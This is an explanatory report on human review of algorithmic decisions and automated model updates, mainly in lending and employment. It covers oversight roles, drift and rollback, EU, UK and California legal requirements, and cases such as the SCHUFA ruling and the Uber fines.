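# Human oversight of high-stakes algorithmic decisions and of automated model updates

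## What does human review of a decision system consist of, and what does updating change?

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions means assigning people to check, and where necessary change, what a computer model contributes to decisions about other people. Lenders use such models to choose whom to lend to, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and welfare agencies and health insurers use them to sort claims. Developers fit the model to records of past cases, and software then applies the resulting pattern to each new person. The pattern holds only on average, so some results are wrong. It can also stop holding as the world changes, and then someone has to replace or repair the model. Oversight therefore covers both individual decisions and the model itself.

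Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Someone must be assigned to monitor the system and intervene when there is reason to. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person who is merely present adds nothing by that measure.

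### From a person's data to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that many US courts use before trial, is simple enough to work through by hand. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the tool, lists nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and earlier convictions. Four of them count towards the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and a missed hearing before that. Each adds points according to how strongly it was associated with missed hearings in past cases. A table converts the total to a score from 1 to 6, where a lower score means the defendant is more likely to attend.

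According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the tool produces scores but does not recommend release or detention. Each local court system writes its own table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which attaches suggested conditions of release to the scores, so two counties can treat the same score differently. The judge, who also has the evidence and the lawyers' arguments, makes the final decision.

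Credit scoring also starts with a probability. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a probability value for a person's ability to meet future payments. Many lenders then use a threshold to make the decision that a judge makes in court. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%. It lends to an applicant at 9% and refuses one at 11%, though the model rates them almost alike. If the lender lowers the threshold to 8%, it refuses both, even though the model has not changed. The threshold is a policy about how much risk to accept, and a person has to choose it.

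A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its model wrongly approves or refuses 5% of them, or 500 people, and nobody at the lender knows which. Its five reviewers each have 140 hours a month for casework, or 42,000 minutes in total. If they review every application, they have 4.2 minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary screen but probably not enough to query a payslip with an employer. If they review one in ten, they have 42 minutes for each, but the other 9,000 applicants receive the model's decision without human review.

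### Gates and switches

What those reviewers can achieve depends partly on their role in the process. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) draws on EU guidelines from 2019 to define the usual terms for these roles. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in the system's decisions, a human *on the loop* supervises the system, and a human *in command* has the final say over the system as a whole. The paper assigns the in-the-loop role to medium and high risks and the on-the-loop role to low risks, which suggests that closer involvement gives more protection.

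Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the spatial picture hides the distinction that matters, and they replace it with a causal picture based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can come out, the person's role is *constitutive*, like a gate. If a decision comes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or altered it, the role is *corrective*, which they compare to a switch.

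The lender's software could prepare a refusal and send it only once a reviewer clicks "approve", or it could prepare the same refusal, wait an hour, and send it unless a reviewer objects. These rules have opposite effects when reviewers don't respond. If all five reviewers are ill on Monday, the approval rule leaves that day's applicants waiting, while the veto rule sends every refusal without anyone reading it. A widely used scale of automation places the two rules at adjacent levels, which suggests that the machine has only slightly more authority under the second.

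Corrective roles also differ in when the person can act. Baum and Laux call the role *synchronous* when the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, even if decisions wait overnight in a batch. An *asynchronous* overseer reads logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system treats later cases. *Anticipatory* oversight means setting limits before the system runs and revising them with experience. At the lender, one employee might pull a doubtful refusal from the outgoing queue, another might study last month's refusals and ask for a better model, and a credit committee might forbid automatic refusals for certain kinds of loan.

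On this analysis, involving a person more closely in decisions does not necessarily make them safer. A reviewer who must approve every case but clicks "approve" without forming a judgment corrects nothing. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a reviewer whose approval is required but perfunctory. They reserve the term "human oversight" for corrective roles whose holders are ready and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing such work, uses the term the same way.

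That last step is partly a matter of definition. A reviewer who has to sign every case and reads each one properly will also catch errors, and Baum and Laux would describe that reviewer as holding both roles. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test which arrangement catches more errors. The distinction is still useful because being necessary to a decision and being able to correct it are separate properties, and an organisation can easily provide one without the other.

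People often hold both roles, which creates a conflict because someone who has to keep the queue moving is part of the process they are watching. Where no second person is available for each case, Baum and Laux recommend an independent, higher-level overseer who looks at patterns across many cases. They also recommend software that shows reviewers where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

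Reviewers can also have formal authority to override a system but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that they were held back by heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override. It also reports that managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides.

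The EDPS draws four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The system must give reviewers a means to intervene. Reviewers need the information to evaluate its output and real freedom to depart from it. They also need intentions that fit the role, which rules out a reviewer who cares only about throughput. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one, even if a person signs off on the decision. The tendency to follow the machine instead of looking for evidence oneself is called *automation bias*.

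### One decision, or all of them

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers by what the overseer can change. In the real-time layer of their radiology example, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer monitors the tool's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, overseers enforce legal and contractual duties; a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order that retraining.

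Two kinds of review follow from this. In *case review*, a person examines one decision about one individual, before or after it takes effect. This is slightly broader than the real-time layer because it includes a second look at a decision when the applicant complains a week later. In *update review*, a person decides whether a changed model may replace the one in use. This is one large decision within the systemic layer.

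Reviewing a case and reviewing an update require different evidence. A case reviewer at the lender reads an applicant's file and judges whether the refusal is right. A decision to depart from the model's output is called an *override*, and it changes one outcome. An update reviewer may never see a file. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and a retrained model is wrong on 4% of them where the current one is wrong on 5%. The new model makes 100 fewer errors a month, but its 400 errors need not all be among the old 500. It might correct 250 of the old errors and make 150 new ones, about people whom the current model treats correctly. Case reviewers don't get to determine who those 150 people are or whether the trade-off is acceptable.

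Changes on this scale are also hard to notice by looking at individual decisions. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, arranged 91% of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 without any human intervention by the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. During that quarter its model tightened credit in response to signs of economic stress, and the rate at which applications turned into loans fell to 20.6%, from 23.9% the quarter before. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that the chief executive, Dave Girouard, conceded that the model was "overreacting" but preferred that to a model that underreacts. Someone reviewing the refusals one at a time could have found each of them defensible, because the overreaction was visible only in the totals.

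The distinction between gates and switches applies to updates too. Someone who must sign off a new model before it is installed is a gate, while someone who can only object before software installs it automatically has a switch. Baum and Laux point out that a role is always relative to some process. An employee who must sign off each new model is a necessary step in the updating process, but relative to any particular loan decision, the same employee is an asynchronous corrector, who can affect later applicants but not earlier ones.

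### Why models change

The usual reason to update is *drift*, a change over time that makes a model less accurate. The applicants may change, for instance when a lender starts advertising to students. The relation between the inputs and the outcome may also change, for instance when interest rates rise and people with the same income and debts default more often than before. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" on its own only for the second kind of change, but the wider use is common.

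*Data corruption*, a fault in the incoming data, can look very similar. The right response is to repair the fault, because the relation that the model should learn has stayed the same. On 17 March 2022 the credit bureau Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Until 8 April, some scoring models used a fixed date where they needed the current one, for example when working out whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Equifax counted more than 600,000 people who received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low, though none of them had become a worse risk, according to a consent order from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2025). A lender that fitted a new model to those scores would have built Equifax's mistake into its own decisions and kept it there after Equifax had fixed the code.

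Drift is harder to tell from corruption because of *label delay*, the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was right. A borrower who takes out a loan in January may not miss a payment until the autumn, so the lender's latest reliable accuracy figures describe decisions made many months ago. The lender usually never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A real lender could therefore only estimate a figure like the invented lender's 5%.

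*Retraining* means fitting the model again, usually on more recent cases. The new model is called a *candidate model* until it replaces the one in use. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier version, typically because the new one performs worse or because its training data turn out to be corrupt. Software can start retraining or rollback without a person. Sadeghian and colleagues add another response, alerting someone and keeping the current model running while there is too little evidence to retrain on.

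Rolling back to an earlier version of a model is often the safe choice. But Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in fields such as credit and healthcare, an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining, and they advise keeping a person in the chain of escalation. At the lender, reviewers could find the model they are checking making last year's mistakes again, with no indication of this on their screens.

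The lender therefore has to decide who may change a decision, who may change the model, and whether each of them must approve a change before it takes effect or can intervene to stop it. It also needs a way to tell whether either person is exercising judgment, because the record can read "approved" whether a reviewer thought for forty minutes or clicked after four seconds.

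## When does the law require human review, and what counts as review?

The legal rules that apply to a decision can depend on whether a reviewer used judgment or only clicked "approve". Data protection law in the EU and the UK treats a decision as automated if the person who signed it did not really consider it, and gives the person affected extra rights. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of AI systems used for listed high-risk purposes, including credit scoring, however many people already take part in the decisions. California has adopted one set of rules for employers and another for businesses that hold consumers' data. Some of these laws already apply, and others start in 2027 or 2028.

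### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) splits the test into three parts: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The hypothetical lender's refusals therefore meet the third part of the test, and whether Article 22 covers them depends on what its five reviewers do.

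European data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if no customer complains. A company may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

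The lender could therefore use its reviewers in two ways. They could consider every application before a decision goes out, which would keep the decisions outside Article 22. Or the lender could automate its decisions under an exception and have the reviewers handle objections. If 200 refused applicants a month objected, the five reviewers could spend three and a half hours on each. But applicants who didn't know they could object, or who gave up, would get no review.

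A company that supplies a score may have to comply with Article 22 even if its customer makes the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in her protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau, which could, would not have owed her Article 22's safeguards.

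Under the ruling, a bureau is also making automated decisions if a lender's reviewers follow its score in almost every case, even though a person signs each decision. The bureau is less likely to be treated this way if the reviewers weigh the score against payslips and bank statements and often depart from it. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a bureau needs to know something about how its customers use the score. What the bureau or lender must then explain to the applicant is a separate question, covered under lending.

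In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the main change as one of form, in which a right not to be subject to automated decisions would become a provision setting out when companies may make them. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, was more cautious. Its explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

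That compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use. Under the accompanying recital, which guides how courts read the article, automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The fact that the lender has five reviewers would therefore not by itself show that automation is unnecessary.

Neither version is law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on their negotiating position. Four days later, Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has a position, and the existing Article 22 applies until they produce a new text.

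### The UK's change from prohibition to permission

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation no longer needs to fit one of three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It can generally do so if it provides four safeguards: it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

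The rules are tighter for sensitive data. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. A lender that fed medical records into its model could not rely on the general permission.

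Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

That definition could affect many decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of UK financial firms reported using AI. About 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. People play some part in the rest of that 55%, and how much they do determines whether the safeguards apply.

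### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider* and the *deployer* of a system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer. A lender that builds a model for its own use, as the hypothetical lender might, is both provider and deployer.

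Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider must also supply the system to the deployer in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias.

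After delivery, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer could therefore breach the Act by leaving nobody free to use the override, even if the provider supplied one that works. An office run like the Polish job centres where managers discouraged overrides would struggle to show that its staff had authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. When a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

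These duties do not apply yet. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide promoted by Microsoft, explains that an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The listed uses include credit scoring, recruitment, access to essential public services and the administration of justice. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards were not ready, and some countries had not designated the bodies that would assess compliance.

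According to CMS, systems on the market before the relevant date can stay exempt from these requirements as long as their design does not change. This gives companies a reason to launch early. It also makes it important to know whether retraining changes a system's design, a question that also arises in approving updates.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting CVs into a searchable database. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a credit score can't qualify.

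If the lender's staff properly consider each application, its decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But its model is still high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and from December 2027 the lender will have to show that those staff are competent, trained and free to disagree with it.

### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on law firms' summaries, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 and that it applies from 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or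 finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

SB 947's requirement is more specific than a right to override. A reviewer with an override can let an output stand because nothing looks wrong, but under SB 947 the employer needs positive support for the output before acting on it. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as slow. A supervisor who sees no obvious mistake on the dashboard has not corroborated the flag. Checking the shift records might show that the scanner was broken, which would be a reason to reject the flag.

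SmarterArticles objects that the reviewer may be checking the machine's output against data from the same machine. This worry is fair when an employer's only records come from the monitoring system, though witnesses and work product can supply independent evidence. Enforcement may be the weaker point. Penalties run to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the Act. They receive notice only after the employer has used the system, whereas an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required advance notice.

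California's privacy agency has also made rules on automated decisions, with duties that apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person's judgment. A decision with human involvement is outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must notify people beforehand and, in general, either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Much of the data in a loan application is exempt from the state's privacy act because a federal financial-privacy law covers it, so the rules may affect a lender's employment decisions more than its loan decisions.

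### What a reviewer has to do

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign off on automated decisions. EU regulators addressed this early. In guidelines quoted in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), they warned that a company cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". This warning leaves open how much a genuine reviewer has to do.

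The ICO's draft guidance gives the fullest answer. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

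A reviewer can have the authority to change a decision without the ability to do so, or the reverse. If the lender's software shows reviewers only an "approve" button, they can't change the outcome, even if their job description authorises them to. If the software also has a button for overriding the decision but managers reprimand anyone who presses it, reviewers have the means to change the outcome but lack the discretion. Four of the criteria concern the reviewer's position, training and timing, which an organisation can largely arrange in advance, but the reviewer has to take the relevant data into account afresh in each case. A well-trained reviewer with full authority who approves a refusal after four seconds has probably not done so.

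The ICO says the reviewer must act before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while it can still be changed. Designing the system beforehand or auditing last month's refusals doesn't count, and neither does typing in the data if the software then decides. In one of the regulator's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges it, so the decision is solely automated. By contrast, an HR manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness is meaningfully involved, even though software raised the alert.

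This bears on Baum and Laux's distinction between gates and switches. Under the lender's veto rule, the reviewer can object at the right time, but if nobody opens a particular file during the hour's wait, nobody has assessed that decision, and it is hard to see how it could pass the ICO's test. A switch counts as review in the cases where someone considers whether to use it.

Checking only a sample fails for the same reason. The ICO expects a reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person, and says ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because some decisions will go unchecked. If the lender gives one application in ten a careful 42-minute review, those 1,000 decisions may have meaningful human involvement, but the other 9,000 are solely automated. The lender can still do this in the UK, but it must give those 9,000 people the four safeguards.

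An organisation that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions has to have its reviewers look at every case, which at the lender leaves 4.2 minutes for each. The ICO sets no minimum time, so nobody can be certain whether 4.2 minutes is enough. Checking a sample carefully could reveal more about the model's errors, and the EDPS lists sampling among its practical approaches to effective oversight. The lender may need to do both, because reading each file matters for the individual applicant, while a sample is better for judging the system.

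The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person was involved in the decision and to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling is often complex, which makes the result hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. A credit score is a form of profiling, so this guidance applies to lenders.

These criteria come from draft guidance dated 31 March 2026 and could still change. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice, but the regulator does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The requirement for meaningful involvement will not depend on the guidance's final wording, because it is in Article 22A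 itself.

### Where other bodies set a different standard

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, puts more weight on what a human reviewer can add. Its tool for organisations, issued for consultation in March 2025, covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and governance. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee who clocked in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma turns an ordinary sum into a suspiciously large one, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error.

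These examples go further than the last of the British criteria, which requires reviewers to consider the data behind the decision. A reviewer at the lender could meet that requirement by rereading every figure the model used and agreeing with the result. The Dutch authority suggests that reviewers should also be able to judge whether something else is relevant and, if necessary, contact the person to find out. It warns that the decision might still count as solely automated if they cannot do this. Public law in some countries gives officials a comparable duty to inquire.

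The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not assume that more human discretion is always better, because reviewers have their own biases and requests for more information can burden the people who receive them. The authority states that the tool is not a checklist, and accepts that simple rule-based systems are generally easier to review than machine-learning models. It also asks whether the organisation should be making the decision at all, which is a prior question that review cannot resolve.

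The EDPS calls human oversight "meaningful" if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS says its paper does not offer a legal interpretation. A reviewer who read each file with care but overrode the model mainly when it was right could meet all five British criteria and still fail under the EDPS definitions. The British criteria do not require an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct, so compliance with them is weak evidence that review reduces errors.

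In a report of 14 September 2026, discussed in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that having a person present is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

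The committee's standard would be hard to meet in practice. A reviewer who sees "high risk: refuse" before reading anything else will find it difficult to form a view that the output has not influenced. The lender might have to hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgment, which takes longer. For now, the standard is a parliamentary committee's view and does not bind the lender.

### What the regulator found among employers

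The UK regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to a summary published by Chambers. Most of those that used automated recruitment tools said the tools only supported their decisions, but the regulator concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring tools that score each candidate's suitability based on written applications or skills tests. Employers usually required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand. This looked like proper review, but employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

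In the ICO's case study, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. A manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in the decision about one candidate but not in the decision about another, even when using the same tool.

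The lender could easily end up in the same position. Suppose its reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 applications closest to the threshold, where the model is least certain. That is a sensible way to manage a queue, but it takes 40,000 of their 42,000 minutes and leaves 15 seconds for each of the other 8,000 applications. If the lender told a regulator that people reviewed all 10,000, the claim would be legally wrong for most applicants, even though a reviewer had clicked through every application. The people furthest below the threshold would get almost no attention, although the model might have misjudged them because of a data error.

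Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the regulator found only that many were "likely" relying on automated decisions. It also did not measure how many good candidates the managers missed. The evidence more strongly supports the narrower claim that an employer's own description of its process is unreliable. In a government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. Those answers covered many uses of AI besides recruitment, but they are the same kind of self-description that proved unreliable when the regulator asked employers for evidence.

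The ICO says employers can either change their process so that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, including a right to human intervention for rejected candidates. If an employer wrongly claims to review everybody, candidates rejected automatically get no human review and are not told that they can ask for it.

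### Uber's reviewers and Uber's automation

Uber has had to defend decisions that its staff had supposedly reviewed and others that, according to a regulator, nobody had reviewed. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases, a defence that a lower court had accepted in 2021.

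The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human intervention to be much more than symbolic, and noted that the company had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the team members had. It therefore treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions under Article 22. The ruling did not require proof that the reviewers had got any particular case wrong. Uber lost on this point because it could not demonstrate what they had contributed, so any organisation has good reason to record more than a reviewer's approval.

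The larger case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). On 17 August 2026 it imposed a third fine, of €824,990,000, for automated decisions about drivers and for giving them too little information.

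The authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some over persistently low ratings. The CNIL, the French authority, summarises the finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions were significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn income through the platform. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities.

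Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. The Dutch authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so its size does not indicate how many drivers lost work.

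This disagreement is partly factual. If a person considered each permanent deactivation, that part of the finding would be hard to defend. A written policy of human review would not be enough to show this, since the 2023 ruling depended on what the reviewers had contributed in practice. For the temporary suspensions, a court would also have to decide the legal question of whether a short loss of access to work is significant enough for Article 22. The EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had appealed and that no court had made a final decision. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of appeals.

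### Duties and dates as of December 2026

| Trigger | Duty | Date | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects (GDPR Article 22) | Fit an exception; under contract or consent, provide human intervention and a way to contest | Since 25 May 2018 | The organisation that decides, including a credit bureau if lenders draw strongly on its scores |
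| UK: significant decision without meaningful human involvement (Articles 22A to 22D) | Provide four safeguards; meet stricter conditions for sensitive data | Since 5 February 2026 | The organisation that decides |
| EU: high-risk AI system (AI Act Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system for oversight; assign competent people with authority | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | The provider for design; the deployer for staffing and use |
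| California: significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment (privacy-agency rules) | Give notice; generally offer an opt-out or a human appeal | 1 January 2027 | Businesses under the state's privacy act |
| California: discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated system (SB 947) | Corroborate the output with other information; notify the worker afterwards | 1 July 2027 | Employers |

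## What does effective review involve in lending and other financial decisions?

A reviewer improves a lending decision mainly by finding information the model lacks, such as that an income figure is wrong or that the applicant has just lost a job. Whether reviewers have the chance to do this depends on where in the process the lender places them, which varies. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, notes that each bank decides how much weight to give scores and where in the process to use them.

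### From score to decision

The hypothetical lender's model adds up points for income, debts and other factors, with more points meaning less risk. The pass mark is 120 points, which corresponds to a 10% chance of default, the highest the lender will accept. The lender doesn't trust the model to tell an applicant with 119 points from one with 121, so it refers everyone between 110 and 130 to a reviewer. Software approves applicants above this referral band and refuses those below it.

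If 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications fall in the band, the five reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each. That leaves 2,000 minutes, enough to review 100 applications from people who complain about an automatic refusal. The other 8,000 decisions are solely automated, and EU and UK law require the lender to treat them as such.

One applicant in the band has 112 points. The model used a monthly income of €2,200, but her bank statements show another €500 from a weekend job. The reviewer confirms the job with the employer, corrects the figure and runs the model again, which gives her 121 points. This is a data correction rather than an override, but the lender should still log it, because ten similar corrections in a week would suggest that its software is missing second jobs. Some errors are harder to spot. The scores that Equifax miscalculated in 2022 looked like any others, and a reviewer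 could at best have noticed that a low score didn't fit a clean repayment record.

A second applicant has 128 points and three years of regular salary payments, but his employer closed last week. Every figure in his file is accurate, but the model has no input for an employer's closure, so the reviewer has to override it.

Reviewers also have to judge whether an application contains enough information for a decision. Under US rules, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision once the application is complete. If the lender has too little data to decide, it can ask for the rest or refuse the application as incomplete. If it has enough, it must decide using that data and can't give "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal.

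### Overrides in both directions

A *low-side override* approves someone who scored below the cut-off, and a *high-side override* refuses someone who scored above it. FICO, which sells credit scores, recommends in *Model Management Best Practices* that lenders give every override a reason code and avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous". If a lender uses separate codes for "second income verified" and "long-standing customer", it can later check whether both groups repaid. If only the first group did, reviewers should stop approving low-scoring applicants just because they are long-standing customers.

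Some bank supervisors expect this kind of tracking. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, told managers to review how overrides performed in *Bulletin 1997-24* (1997). Bahrain's central bank requires banks to name the staff who may approve overrides of a model's rating and to track those cases separately (rule *CA-5.8.39*).

Lenders can use repayment to judge low-side overrides because they made the loans. Suppose reviewers approve 100 people to whom the model gave an average default risk of 12%, and seven of them default. This suggests that the reviewers picked people with a lower risk than the model estimated, but seven or fewer defaults would happen by luck about one time in thirteen even if the model's estimate was right and the reviewers added nothing. The lender therefore needs more than one batch before drawing a conclusion. A single default is even weaker evidence, since about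 nine in every hundred borrowers with a 9% risk will default even if the lender was right to accept all of them. Good results also don't justify lending to other people with low scores, because the reviewers chose these 100 for particular reasons.

High-side overrides produce no repayment record because the lender turned the applicants away. FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants to see what happens. Suppose reviewers refuse 50 applicants a month whom the model gave a 7% risk of default, and the lender approves five of them at random. After a year it has made 60 such loans. About four will default if the model was right, and about twelve if the true risk was 20%. Random selection matters because reviewers would pick the applicants they doubted least. The test loses money whenever the reviewers were right, and it would make no sense for an applicant who submitted a forged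 payslip.

FICO also advises checking high-side overrides for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Regulation B, the main US rule on credit discrimination, stopped recognising that test on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Treating an applicant worse because of race or sex remains unlawful, and a list of overrides by reviewer and reason code is one of the few places a lender could detect it.

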